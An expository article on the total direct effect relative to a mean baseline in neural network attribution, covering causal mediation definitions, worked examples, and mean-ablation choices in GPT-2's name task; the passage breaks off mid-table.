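# Total direct effect and the mean baseline in explaining neural network outputs

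## Networks, components and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate calculations. Attribution means measuring how much one of those calculations, or one piece of the input, contributed to a particular output. The total direct effect relative to a mean baseline is one measure of this contribution. It comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the paths through which a cause produces its effect.

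GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it rates "Mary" as the most probable next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model performs this task, which they call indirect object identification. The correct answer is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. It is also a single token (one unit of the model's vocabulary, here a whole word), which makes success easy to score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this as one reason for choosing the task.

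Suppose a researcher wants to know how much one of the model's 144 attention heads, units that carry information from one word to another, contributed to "Mary". The researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the head had produced a different output, and must choose that output. It could be nothing, the head's usual output, or its output on a sentence about different people. Later parts of the model also respond to the head, so the researcher must decide whether changes in them count towards the head's contribution.

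### A network as a graph

Drawing the network as a graph makes both decisions easier to state. Each node is an intermediate result, and an arrow runs from one node to another wherever the first is a direct input to the second. The arrows never form a loop, so one can compute the nodes in order from the input to the output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) set up the attribution problem this way in *AtP*, and note that the choice of nodes determines how fine-grained the answer can be.

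A *component* is any part of a network whose output researchers can read and replace. It may be an entire layer, a single attention head or a single neuron, and this choice greatly affects the number of components. For five language models of two to four billion parameters, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 components at the level of heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 at the level of neurons. Researchers often treat the same component at each token position as a separate node, since a head may do something different at "Mary" than at the final "to". Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes this way for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The count matters because the plain method of testing components needs a separate run of the network for each one.

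The *clean run* is the network's ordinary computation on the input being explained, with no outputs replaced. Researchers usually store every component's output during this run so they can compare later results with it and put some of those outputs back.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. It then adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total at each position to which every later part of the network adds its output. This view of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

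GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads. At a given position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to average vectors it derives from the residual streams there, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), follows the heads and works on each position separately. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes this layer as a set of neurons, each of which computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the product to the layer's output. Each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864 in the model.

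If $x_l$ is the residual stream that enters layer $l$, $h_{l,j}$ the output of the layer's head $j$, and $m_l$ the output of its feed-forward layer, then the stream that leaves the layer is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_j h_{l,j} + m_l .$$

The input to $m_l$ includes what the heads of the same layer have added. What an early component adds stays in the sum, so it is part of every later component's input. Li and Subramani conclude that the graph's arrows connect components in distant layers as well as in neighbouring ones.

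Only the attention heads move information between positions. The model makes its prediction at the final "to", and "Mary" is near the start of the sentence, so some head or chain of heads must have carried information about "Mary" forward. Attribution is meant to identify those heads and measure how much each one mattered.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream. It recentres the vector at each position, divides it by a measure of its size and rescales each entry by a learned factor. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so changing one component also rescales the other components in the sum, usually only slightly. The *unembedding* matrix, a table with one list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the normalised vector into one score per token, called the token's *logit*. To obtain probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides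 each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

The *logit difference* is the logit of one token minus the logit of another, in the example "Mary" minus "John". It is positive when the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so a difference of 3 means that "Mary" is about twenty times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit difference and by the probability of the correct name. The logit difference suits attribution because it cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of a component that promotes names in general.

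### Interventions and mediators

An *intervention* sets a component's output to a value the researcher chooses, regardless of its inputs, and then recomputes the nodes that depend on it. The text and the model's weights stay the same. This differs from looking for heads whose output correlates with the answer, because such a head may share a cause with the answer without affecting it. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019) explain, for studies of people, that setting a variable to a fixed value breaks its link with its own causes. Any resulting change in the outcome must therefore come from the variable.

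A *mediator* is a quantity that depends on the part under study and in turn affects the output. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works, so aspirin is a mediator between the drug and recovery. To find out what the drug does on its own, one would compare the same patient with and without the drug, keeping aspirin at the level that patient would take in one of the two conditions. Pearl explains that ordinary trials cannot generally do this because it would mean observing one patient under both conditions. It is possible with a neural network, because one can run the network on the same sentence repeatedly, store what each component produced, and put the stored values back where needed.

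For an attention head in GPT-2 small, the mediators are the feed-forward layer in the same layer and all the heads and feed-forward layers in later layers. A head in the last layer has only the first of these. Oskin notes that models in the GPT-NeoX line compute the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel from the same input, so a head in those models has no mediator within its own layer.

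What counts as a mediator also depends on the question. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) examines how a prompt such as "The nurse said that" influences the gender of the model's continuation. In that case, the neurons are mediators between the prompt and the output. When the question is how much a neuron itself contributes, the neuron is the treatment, and its mediators are downstream.

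The measured effect of changing a component depends on whether its mediators, the components between it and the output, are recomputed. In an invented three-node network, component A outputs a number, component B outputs twice that number, and the final node adds the two. In the clean run, A outputs 5 and B outputs 10, so the network outputs 15. Setting A to 3 and recomputing B lowers B to 6 and the network's output to 9, a drop of 6. Setting A to 3 but holding B at its clean-run value of 10 lowers the output to 13, a drop of 2. The change in A therefore causes 2 points of the full drop directly and the other 4 through B.

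### Baselines

Both drops depend on replacing A's value with 3. A value that stands in for a component or an input feature when we treat it as absent is called a *baseline*. If we hold B at 10 again and use 0 as the baseline for A, the output falls by 5. If we use 7, it rises by 2. On the same input, then, A pushed the output up a good deal relative to 0, pushed it up slightly relative to 3, and pulled it down relative to 7, so we can't say how much A mattered without specifying the baseline.

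Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, include this dependence in their definition of attribution for input features. They observe that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with a case in which the cause is absent. They suggest using a black image as that case for a network that recognises objects in images.

Components inside a network rarely offer anything so natural. A head has no setting that plainly counts as "off", since some vector is always its output. Researchers therefore have to choose a value to write in, a procedure they call ablation, and three choices are common, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) sets side by side:

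- *Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros.
- *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average output over a chosen set of inputs, the *reference distribution*.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the component's output on another input, drawn at random.

In text models, a component has an output at every token position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) both use a separate average for each position, so the component's output at the fourth token is replaced with its average output at the fourth token. The mean is attractive because it removes what is particular to the current input and keeps what the component outputs throughout the reference distribution, although whether this is equivalent to the component being absent is open to dispute.

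These terms specify only the replacement value, not how to treat the mediators. Researchers ordinarily let the network recompute everything after the ablated component. For example, the mean ablations in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* replace a layer's output with the mean and run the model again from there. If A's average in the three-node network is 3, an ordinary mean ablation of A therefore gives a drop of 6.

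### The total direct effect and its name

The total direct effect relative to a mean baseline is the change in a network's output when we replace a component or input feature with its mean and hold the mediators at their clean-run values. For A, whose mean is 3, the effect is 2.

To measure an attention head's total direct effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John", the researcher first runs GPT-2 small on the sentence and stores the outputs of all components. The researcher then replaces the head's output at the final "to" with its average over the reference distribution, while keeping the outputs of all later heads and feed-forward layers as they were in the clean run. The final normalisation and the unembedding turn the altered residual stream into logits. The total direct effect is the clean logit difference minus the new one. A positive result means that the head's output on this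 sentence, compared with its average output, favoured "Mary" over "John" through the head's own addition to the stream.

The total direct effect can be confused with the *total effect*. A component's total effect is the change that follows when one replaces the component and recomputes everything downstream, which for A is 6. The total direct effect leaves out those downstream changes. The word "total" distinguishes it from the *pure direct effect*, which also keeps the mediators fixed but gives them the values they would take under the baseline. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes the distinction in medical terms, where the mediator takes the value it would have without the exposure in the pure version and with the exposure in the total version.

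Nguyen and colleagues avoid the labels "pure" and "total" for direct effects because they find it confusing to use "total" in both "total direct effect" and "total effect". In the three-node network, the pure and total direct effects of A are both 2 because the network only adds its parts together. The two effects can differ when a component's influence depends on its mediators' values.

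## The total direct effect and the other causal effects

Defining the total and pure direct effects exactly requires notation in which a component and its mediators can take values from different runs. Let $Y(a, m)$ be the network's output when the component has the value $a$ and the mediators have the values $m$. Let $M(a)$ be the values the network computes for the mediators when the component has the value $a$. The component's clean-run value is $x$ and its baseline is $\bar{x}$. Parts of the network that do not depend on the component, such as heads in earlier layers, keep their clean-run values throughout, so the notation omits them.

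A head in an early layer has many mediators, and some of them depend on others. $M(x)$ lists all their values in the clean run. $M(\bar{x})$ lists all their values after a researcher ablates the head and lets every later component respond to the ablation and to changes in the other components.

### Four outputs and five effects

Two settings for the component and two for the mediators give four possible outputs.

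| | Mediators at $M(x)$ | Mediators at $M(\bar{x})$ |
|---|---|---|
| Component at $x$ | $Y(x, M(x))$: the clean run | $Y(x, M(\bar{x}))$: a mixed state |
| Component at $\bar{x}$ | $Y(\bar{x}, M(x))$: a mixed state | $Y(\bar{x}, M(\bar{x}))$: an ordinary ablation |

Each of the causal effects is a difference between two of these outputs.

| Effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $Y(x, M(x)) - Y(\bar{x}, M(\bar{x}))$ |
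| Total direct effect (TDE) | $Y(x, M(x)) - Y(\bar{x}, M(x))$ |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | $Y(x, M(\bar{x})) - Y(\bar{x}, M(\bar{x}))$ |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | $Y(\bar{x}, M(x)) - Y(\bar{x}, M(\bar{x}))$ |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | $Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(\bar{x}))$ |

Both direct effects change the component with the mediators held fixed, and both indirect effects change the mediators with the component held fixed. The "total" effects start from the clean run, and the "pure" effects end at the ordinary ablation.

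There are two ways to get from the clean run to the ablation one step at a time. If one changes the component first and the mediators second, the output passes through $Y(\bar{x}, M(x))$:

$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{Y(x, M(x)) - Y(\bar{x}, M(x))}_{\text{TDE}} + \underbrace{Y(\bar{x}, M(x)) - Y(\bar{x}, M(\bar{x}))}_{\text{PIE}} .$$

If one changes the mediators first, it passes through the other mixed state:

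$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(\bar{x}))}_{\text{TIE}} + \underbrace{Y(x, M(\bar{x})) - Y(\bar{x}, M(\bar{x}))}_{\text{PDE}} .$$

In each line the middle output is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels, and the identities hold for any network. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives both for averages over a population. The terms can have opposite signs. Self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one, is a negative PIE, so it makes the total effect smaller than the total direct effect.

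For a numerical case, take an invented network in which component A outputs $x$, component B copies it, so that $m = x$, and the final node computes

$$y = 2x + 3m + 4xm .$$

Let A's clean-run value be 1 and its baseline 0. The clean output is $2 + 3 + 4 = 9$ and the ablated output is 0. With A at 0 and B held at 1, the output is 3, and with A at 1 and B held at 0, it is 2. The total effect is therefore 9, the total direct effect is $9 - 3 = 6$, the pure direct effect is $2 - 0 = 2$, the pure indirect effect is $3 - 0 = 3$, and the total indirect effect is $9 - 2 = 7$. The total effect equals the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect ($6 + 3 = 9$), and also the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect ($2 + 7 = 9$). One researcher could therefore correctly report that two thirds of A's effect is direct, and another that two ninths is.

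### Interaction between a component and its mediators

The disagreement comes from the term $4xm$, which is present only when A and B are both active. Moving A from 0 to 1 changes the output by $2 + 4m$, which is 6 when B is at its clean-run value and 2 when B is at its baseline value. The difference between the two direct effects is the *mediated interaction*:

$$\text{TDE} - \text{PDE} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(\bar{x}, M(x)) - Y(x, M(\bar{x})) + Y(\bar{x}, M(\bar{x})) ,$$

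here $9 - 3 - 2 + 0 = 4$. It needs A to change B, which makes it look indirect, and it needs A itself to be present alongside B, which makes it look direct. The total direct effect includes it and the pure direct effect leaves it out. The total and pure indirect effects differ by the same 4, so the total effect is also the sum of the PDE, the PIE and the mediated interaction: $2 + 3 + 4$.

The interaction depends on the baseline. In this network it equals $4(x - \bar{x})^2$. If A's baseline were 0.5 instead of 0, the interaction would be 1, the total direct effect would be 3, and the pure direct effect would be 2. The two direct effects get closer as the baseline approaches the clean-run value.

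In extreme cases one direct effect is zero and the other is the whole effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the treatment helps this patient only when aspirin is present. If the output is 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery, then only one of the four outputs is 1, the one with both treatment and aspirin. The pure direct effect (PDE), which Pearl calls the natural direct effect, is $0 - 0 = 0$, and he concludes that the treatment has no such effect for this patient. The total direct effect is $1 - 0 = 1$.

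The total direct effect can also be smaller than the pure direct effect. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2004) describes people in whom the treatment causes an intermediate condition, and either one is enough to produce the outcome. If the treatment is removed but the intermediate condition remains, the outcome still occurs, so the total direct effect is 0. The outcome also occurs if they receive the treatment without developing the intermediate condition, so the pure direct effect is 1. The paper counts both kinds of person as direct or indirect cases depending on the level at which the intermediate is fixed.

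In a network, an earlier component's direct contribution and a later component may each be useless without the other. The earlier component's total direct effect then includes everything the two achieve together. A mediator may instead supply the same information as the component, in which case the component's total direct effect may be zero even though the component could have produced the answer alone. A total direct effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component has no direct route to the output.

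### The controlled direct effect and the four-way decomposition

One can also hold the mediators at a level $m^*$ that comes from neither run. The result is a *controlled direct effect*,

$$\text{CDE}(m^*) = Y(x, m^*) - Y(\bar{x}, m^*) ,$$

and there is one for each choice of $m^*$. In the example it is $2 + 4m^*$. On a single input, the total direct effect is the controlled direct effect at $m^* = M(x)$, and the pure direct effect is the controlled direct effect at $m^* = M(\bar{x})$. The distinction matters over many inputs. A controlled effect uses the same $m^*$ for all of them, whereas $M(x)$ and $M(\bar{x})$ vary with the input. If a researcher froze every later layer at its average over a dataset and then ablated a head, the resulting change would be a controlled direct effect.

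The pure direct effect can itself contain some interaction, if the mediators are active even when the component is at its baseline. Since 2014 epidemiologists have had a four-way decomposition that separates this part out:

$$\text{TE} = \text{CDE}(m^*) + \text{INT}_{\text{ref}} + \text{INT}_{\text{med}} + \text{PIE} .$$

$\text{INT}_{\text{med}}$ is the mediated interaction. $\text{INT}_{\text{ref}}$, the *reference interaction*, is the pure direct effect minus $\text{CDE}(m^*)$. Taking $m^* = 0$, it is 0 in the example above, because B is 0 whenever A is. To make it visible, let B output $x + 1$ instead. B is then 2 in the clean run and 1 after the ablation, and the output falls from 16 to 3. The total effect of 13 splits as follows:

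| Part | Value | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at $m^* = 0$ | 2 | A alone |
| Reference interaction | 4 | A together with the activity B has anyway |
| Mediated interaction | 4 | A together with the activity A causes in B |
| Pure indirect effect | 3 | only the activity A causes in B |

The pure direct effect is the sum of the first two rows, 6, and the total direct effect is the sum of the first three, 10. So the total direct effect includes everything that would disappear if A's direct path to the output were set to its baseline, including any part that B helped produce.

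### The questions behind the definitions

Epidemiologists needed these distinctions because their usual method ignored them. In that method, as Kaufman and colleagues describe it, researchers estimate the effect of an exposure on a disease, estimate it again after adjusting for a suspected mediator, and take the reduction as the share that the mediator explains. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that this adjustment can give biased results even when the exposure is randomised, including in a crossover trial, where each person spends time both exposed and unexposed.

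The pure direct effect goes back to that 1992 paper. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) restates it as the effect a treatment would have had if something had blocked its effect on the intermediate variable. The paper's example is a trial of quitting smoking, in which smoking may cause heart attacks by raising blood pressure and in other ways. One would find the part of smoking's effect that does not go through blood pressure by comparing smokers with non-smokers while giving the smokers the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers.

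According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, researchers left these effects alone for nine years because experiments could not in general measure them. Interest returned when Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, gave conditions for estimating them and described decisions for which they would be useful. Pearl called them "natural" effects because the mediator keeps the value it would naturally have for that person.

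His example of the drug, the headaches and the aspirin separates the questions:

- The total effect shows how much the drug helps the population given how people use aspirin now.
- A controlled direct effect shows how much the drug helps at a set dose of aspirin, which a doctor would want to know before encouraging or discouraging aspirin during treatment.
- The natural, or pure, direct effect shows whether the drug would still work if its maker removed the headaches, with each patient taking only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug.
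- The natural, or pure, indirect effect shows how much patients would gain if they took no drug but as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

For the same patients, who took the drug and the aspirin that came with it, the total direct effect instead measures how much of their recovery they would lose if the drug's own action disappeared and the aspirin stayed. This is close to the usual question in attribution, which is what a component contributed to a clean run that has already happened.

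Pearl's 2014 article makes a related distinction between the two indirect effects. The total indirect effect, which is the total effect minus the pure direct effect, measures how much of the response is owed to mediation. Pearl calls this the necessary component of mediation. The pure indirect effect, which he calls the sufficient component, measures how much of the response mediation explains. The same reasoning applies to the direct path. In the first example, A's direct contribution is necessary for 6 of the 9 points and sufficient for 2 of them when B is at its baseline.

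### The cross-world objection

In medicine, both mixed states require the same patient under both conditions, which is the obstacle Pearl saw in ordinary trials. Robins and colleagues call such a quantity *cross-world*, meaning that it assigns two different values to the same variable. They explain that to observe one, an experimenter would have to record a person's mediator in one condition and impose that value on the same person in the other. This is possible only in the rare cases where a valid crossover trial is possible.

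Statisticians can estimate the natural effects anyway if they make assumptions. When nothing confounds the relations between treatment, mediator and outcome, Pearl shows that the natural direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is without treatment:

$$\text{PDE} = \sum_m \big( E[Y \mid x, m] - E[Y \mid \bar{x}, m] \big)\, P(m \mid \bar{x}) .$$

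Replacing the weights with $P(m \mid x)$, the probability of each mediator value under treatment, gives the total direct effect. The formula also requires the mediator in one world to be statistically independent of the outcome in the other, and no experiment on these three variables can test that.

Robins and colleagues construct a case in which this last assumption fails and nobody could detect the failure. People at risk of river blindness either join a randomised trial of the drug ivermectin or belong to an observational study, where they choose whether to take it. Trial participants can also visit a clinic that treats a harmful immune reaction to the drug. People differ in how willing they are to accept medical care. This willingness affects who takes ivermectin in the observational study, which has no clinic, and who uses the clinic in the trial, where ivermectin is assigned at random.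 Willingness therefore doesn't influence both the mediator and the outcome in either world alone, and an experiment that randomised both study membership and ivermectin would show no confounding. But the pure direct effect combines the mediator from one world with the outcome from the other, so the formula can give the wrong answer for it.

Critics with a strict Popperian view of science consider a theory that yields such conclusions unscientific, because some of its predictions cannot be refuted. Robins and Richardson report this objection but do not fully accept it. They note that many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or infeasible, and that the experiments researchers do carry out also rest on untestable assumptions, such as that the intervention did only what the experimenter intended.

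Pearl responded by describing an experiment that would measure the effect. The smoking version that Robins and colleagues discuss assumes that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in a cigarette cause them without affecting blood pressure. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a smoker's exposure to the other substances but a non-smoker's blood pressure, so comparing them with non-smokers gives the pure direct effect of smoking. Likewise, comparing ordinary smokers with people who take only nicotine would give the total direct effect. Robins and colleagues point out that this experiment does not intervene on the mediator, blood pressure. It splits the treatment into two parts and sets them separately, so no quantity has to hold two values at once.

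### Running both worlds in a network

The practical difficulty doesn't arise in a neural network, because a researcher can store $M(x)$ and $M(\bar{x})$ and impose either value under either setting of the component. The researcher can then measure all four outputs on one network and one input, without averaging over a population or making an assumption about confounding.

Splitting the treatment also works for neural networks. We can picture a head's output as two copies, one going to the later components and the other straight to the final readout. The total direct effect is the effect of setting the second copy to the baseline and leaving the first unchanged. No part of the network then has two values, and the intervention only changes what is sent along one connection.

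This makes the total direct effect computable, but the mixed state may not be informative about the network. In that state, the later components behave as though the head had produced $x$, while the readout receives $\bar{x}$. Inputs may never produce this combination. Training adjusted the weights on states that inputs do produce, so the network might not behave sensibly in other states.

Suppose that the final node of the invented network also subtracts $100(m - x)^2$. B still copies A, so $m - x$ is zero and the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input and under every ordinary ablation of A. But holding B at 1 while setting A to 0 now gives an output of $3 - 100 = -97$, which raises A's total direct effect from 6 to 106. The pure indirect effect becomes $-97$, so the total effect is still 9.

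The figure of 106 can be defended on the grounds that the two networks have different mechanisms and a causal measure should reflect that. But the penalty plays no part in what the network does on real inputs, so the figure would mislead a user who wanted to know why the output was 9. Whether the figure is appropriate depends on whether attribution should describe the mechanism under all possible settings or only how it operates on the inputs the network receives. The example is artificial, and a real network's readout may be far better behaved, but this has to be checked for each network.

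### Which direct effect a study has measured

Interpretability researchers call both quantities the "direct effect", so the reader has to check the procedure to tell which one is meant. In the table below, "ablated run" means a run on the same input with the component set to its baseline and everything downstream recomputed.

| Starting run | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | Size of the change |
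|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Component to its baseline | Nothing downstream | TE |
| Clean | Component to its baseline | Mediators at clean-run values | TDE |
| Clean | Mediators to ablated-run values | Component at its clean-run value | TIE |
| Ablated | Component to its clean-run value | Mediators at ablated-run values | PDE |
| Ablated | Mediators to clean-run values | Component at its baseline | PIE |

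The effect is the starting output minus the new output in the first three rows, and the new output minus the starting output in the last two.

A common description of the method, changing the component and holding everything else at its original value, fits both the TDE and the PDE. In Pearl's definition, the original condition is the reference, the patient before treatment, and the change introduces the treatment, so holding the mediators at their original values gives a pure direct effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* follows this pattern. Its treatment is an edit to the prompt, and it measures the direct effect by keeping a neuron at the value it had before the edit. In an ablation study, the original condition is the clean run and the change removes the component, so holding everything else at its original value gives a total direct effect.

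Pearl states as a theorem that the total effect of going from $\bar{x}$ to $x$ equals the natural indirect effect of the same transition minus the natural direct effect of the reverse transition, from $x$ to $\bar{x}$. The reverse natural direct effect is $Y(\bar{x}, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))$, which is the total direct effect with its sign flipped. It may therefore be correct to call the result of an ablation with frozen mediators a "natural direct effect", for the transition from the clean value to the baseline.

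A researcher can also start from a run on another input, copying a head's output from the "Mary and John" sentence into a run on a sentence about other people and freezing the later layers in that run. Earlier heads and the other heads in the same layer then also have the other sentence's values. The procedure resembles the one for a pure direct effect, but those other heads may account for part of the difference from the table's figure.

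None of this affects the number when the component and its mediators do not interact. Suppose that the output has the form $Y(a, m) = f(a) + g(m)$. Then

$$\text{TDE} = f(x) + g(M(x)) - f(\bar{x}) - g(M(x)) = f(x) - f(\bar{x}) ,$$

and the pure direct effect is $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$ too, since whatever value the mediators have cancels. The functions $f$ and $g$ can be as complicated as one likes, and so can the way the mediators respond to the component. All that matters is that the two contributions add at the end, which is nearly true of a transformer, where the residual stream sums them before the final normalisation.

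Kaufman and colleagues find that, even without confounding, epidemiologists can reliably divide a total effect into direct and indirect parts only if exposure and intermediate do not interact in anyone in the population. Observed data cannot confirm that no such interaction exists. With a neural network, however, a researcher can compute all four outputs on the input in question and check whether the mediated interaction is zero.

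## The mean as a baseline and what it assumes

All of the causal effects depend on the baseline $\bar{x}$. With a mean baseline, the researcher calculates this value instead of choosing it freely, but still has to decide which inputs to average over and how to align them. Using the mean to represent the component's absence also assumes that a constant output deserves no credit, that the reference inputs define what is normal, that the network can process an average, and that one can average a component while leaving everything that depends on it unchanged.

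### Computing the mean

Let $h(u)$ be the component's output on an input $u$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a reference distribution and draw inputs $u_1, \dots, u_n$ from it.
2. Run the network on each input and record $h(u_i)$.
3. Average the recordings entry by entry, $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(u_i)$, and store the result.
4. Run the network on the input under study with $\bar{x}$ in place of the component's output.

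For the total direct effect (TDE), the researcher also holds the mediators at their clean-run values in the last step.

With text, the researcher must decide which token positions to average together.

| One average for | What the replacement keeps | What it erases |
|---|---|---|
| All positions together | What the component tends to output anywhere in the reference inputs | Position, grammatical role and the particular words |
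| Each position | Also whatever depends on position | Grammatical role, where it varies between inputs, and the particular words |
| Each position within each prompt template | Also grammatical role and the template's fixed wording | The words that fill the template's slots |

*Beyond Importance* (2026) aligns prompts at the token position that corresponds to the answer and averages over a pool of matched prompt pairs. However the reference inputs are grouped, dividing them more finely brings each group's mean closer, on average, to the outputs it replaces, so the replacement removes less.

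*Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls an ablation *total* if the replacement value is independent of the input. A single average over all positions meets this condition, but a separate average for each template does not, because the replacement still depends on the input's template.

### The reference distribution in *Interpretability in the Wild*

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and used each template with the first two names in both orders. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these words is a single token, so a given position in a template always has the same role.

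The same token position can hold different kinds of words in different templates. The fourth token is "and" in a sentence that begins "Then, Mary and John", but "John" in one that begins "After Mary and John". An average over both would mix what a head does at a conjunction with what it does at a name. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a separate mean for each template to preserve the grammatical information that its sentences share.

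"Interpretability in the Wild" takes the mean over altered versions of the task's sentences. In the original sentences, one name always appears twice, and the model has to use this repetition to find the answer. If the mean were taken over those sentences, the mean output of a head that signals a repeated name would still contain that signal. The altered sentences use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so they have no repeated name and no single plausible answer.

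The resulting mean erases which names appear and the fact that one is repeated, but keeps the template's grammar and, in Wang and colleagues' example, the fact that a head is outputting a name. In what they call a knockout, they replaced the output of every head outside a proposed set of 26 with its mean, and the model kept 87% of its average logit difference. They measured direct effects differently, by copying a head's output from one altered sentence at a time, so those effects are not relative to a mean baseline.

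### Constant contributions

If a component gives the same output on every reference input, that output is its mean. If it also gives this output on the input under study, replacing the output with the mean changes nothing, so the component's total effect (TE) and TDE are both zero, however large the output. For example, suppose a spam filter flags a message when its score is above zero, and one component always subtracts 2 from the score. Without the component, the filter would flag much more mail, but relative to a mean baseline the component contributes nothing to any decision.

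*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) gives a good argument for this result, which it attributes to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. If a head adds 100 to the residual stream on every input, setting its output to zero could badly damage the model, even though that output does not depend on the input. The head acts as a *bias*, a fixed quantity that a network adds on every input. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that later components may rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias, and suggest that this may be why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

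If we subtract a constant vector $c$ from a head's output and add $c$ to a bias at the same point in the residual stream, every later component receives what it received before, so the network's output is unchanged on every input. The head's mean also falls by $c$, so the difference between its output and its mean stays the same, and so do its effects relative to the mean baseline. The effect of zero ablation can change, because zeroing the head no longer removes $c$. A measure based on zero therefore depends partly on whether training happened to store a constant in a head or in a bias.

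A constant may still be necessary to the network, wherever the network stores it. Bhargav and Gu trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each term is a multiple of the previous term plus a fixed vector. When they replaced the outputs of the heads in the middle layer with their means over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that these heads' outputs depend little on their inputs and that the heads are therefore comparatively less useful. One head's weights also suggested that it adds information in a single direction, much like a bias.

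The small rise in error shows that variation in the heads' outputs matters little for the model's accuracy. It does not show that the heads are less useful, because mean ablation keeps their constant contribution. Mean ablation would give the same result whether the model performed equally well without this constant or failed completely. Zeroing the heads could help distinguish these cases, although a failure might also come from putting later components into an unfamiliar state.

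The online post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* reports a case that may involve a constant of this kind. It examines a feature from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal state into separate features. Zeroing one attention head reduced the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean increased it by 7%. One would expect this if the head's average output supported the feature and its variation did not. However, the post covers only one head and one feature, and its author did not try resample ablation.

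The mean baseline also affects how credit adds up over many inputs. Suppose the final readout is linear, so that the TDE on an input is $w \cdot (h - \bar{x})$, where $w$ is a list of weights. If $w$ is the same for every input and the researcher explains the same inputs used to compute the mean, the effects average to exactly zero. A component of the spam filter that pushes some messages towards "spam" must then push others away from it by the same total amount.

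In the name task the weights vary, because the relevant difference is "Mary" minus "John" in one sentence and "Alice" minus "Bob" in another. The average effect over the reference distribution is then

$$E[w \cdot (h - \bar{x})] = E[(w - \bar{w}) \cdot (h - \bar{x})] ,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the weights. The right-hand side is the covariance between the head's output and the direction that counts as correct, summed over the entries of the two vectors. A head that copies the right name forward can thus have a positive average effect, while a head that always writes the same vector cannot, even if that vector favours a name that is often the answer.

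### Information that all the reference inputs share

Whether a contribution is constant depends on the reference distribution. Every sentence in the original task repeats a name, but the altered sentences that Wang and colleagues averaged over do not, so measuring against their mean can reveal the effects of the repetition. A researcher who suspects that a constant feature matters can choose reference inputs that lack it.

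The comparison also cannot reveal information that every reference input shares with the input under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of replacing activations from "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with those from "Joe Biden is the leader of". This locates the components that distinguish the two politicians, but misses components that register that the answer is a country or the sentence is about a political leader. Averaging over a thousand sentences of the same form would not help, since the mean would also contain the shared information. The missed components might have a large effect relative to a mean over general text.

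Wang and colleagues' experiments on another group of heads show how much the choice can matter. Four heads in GPT-2 small reduce the attention that later heads give to the subject's name, "John" in the running example. They do so with two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where it first appeared. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and let the rest of the model respond:

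| Source of the replacement outputs | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
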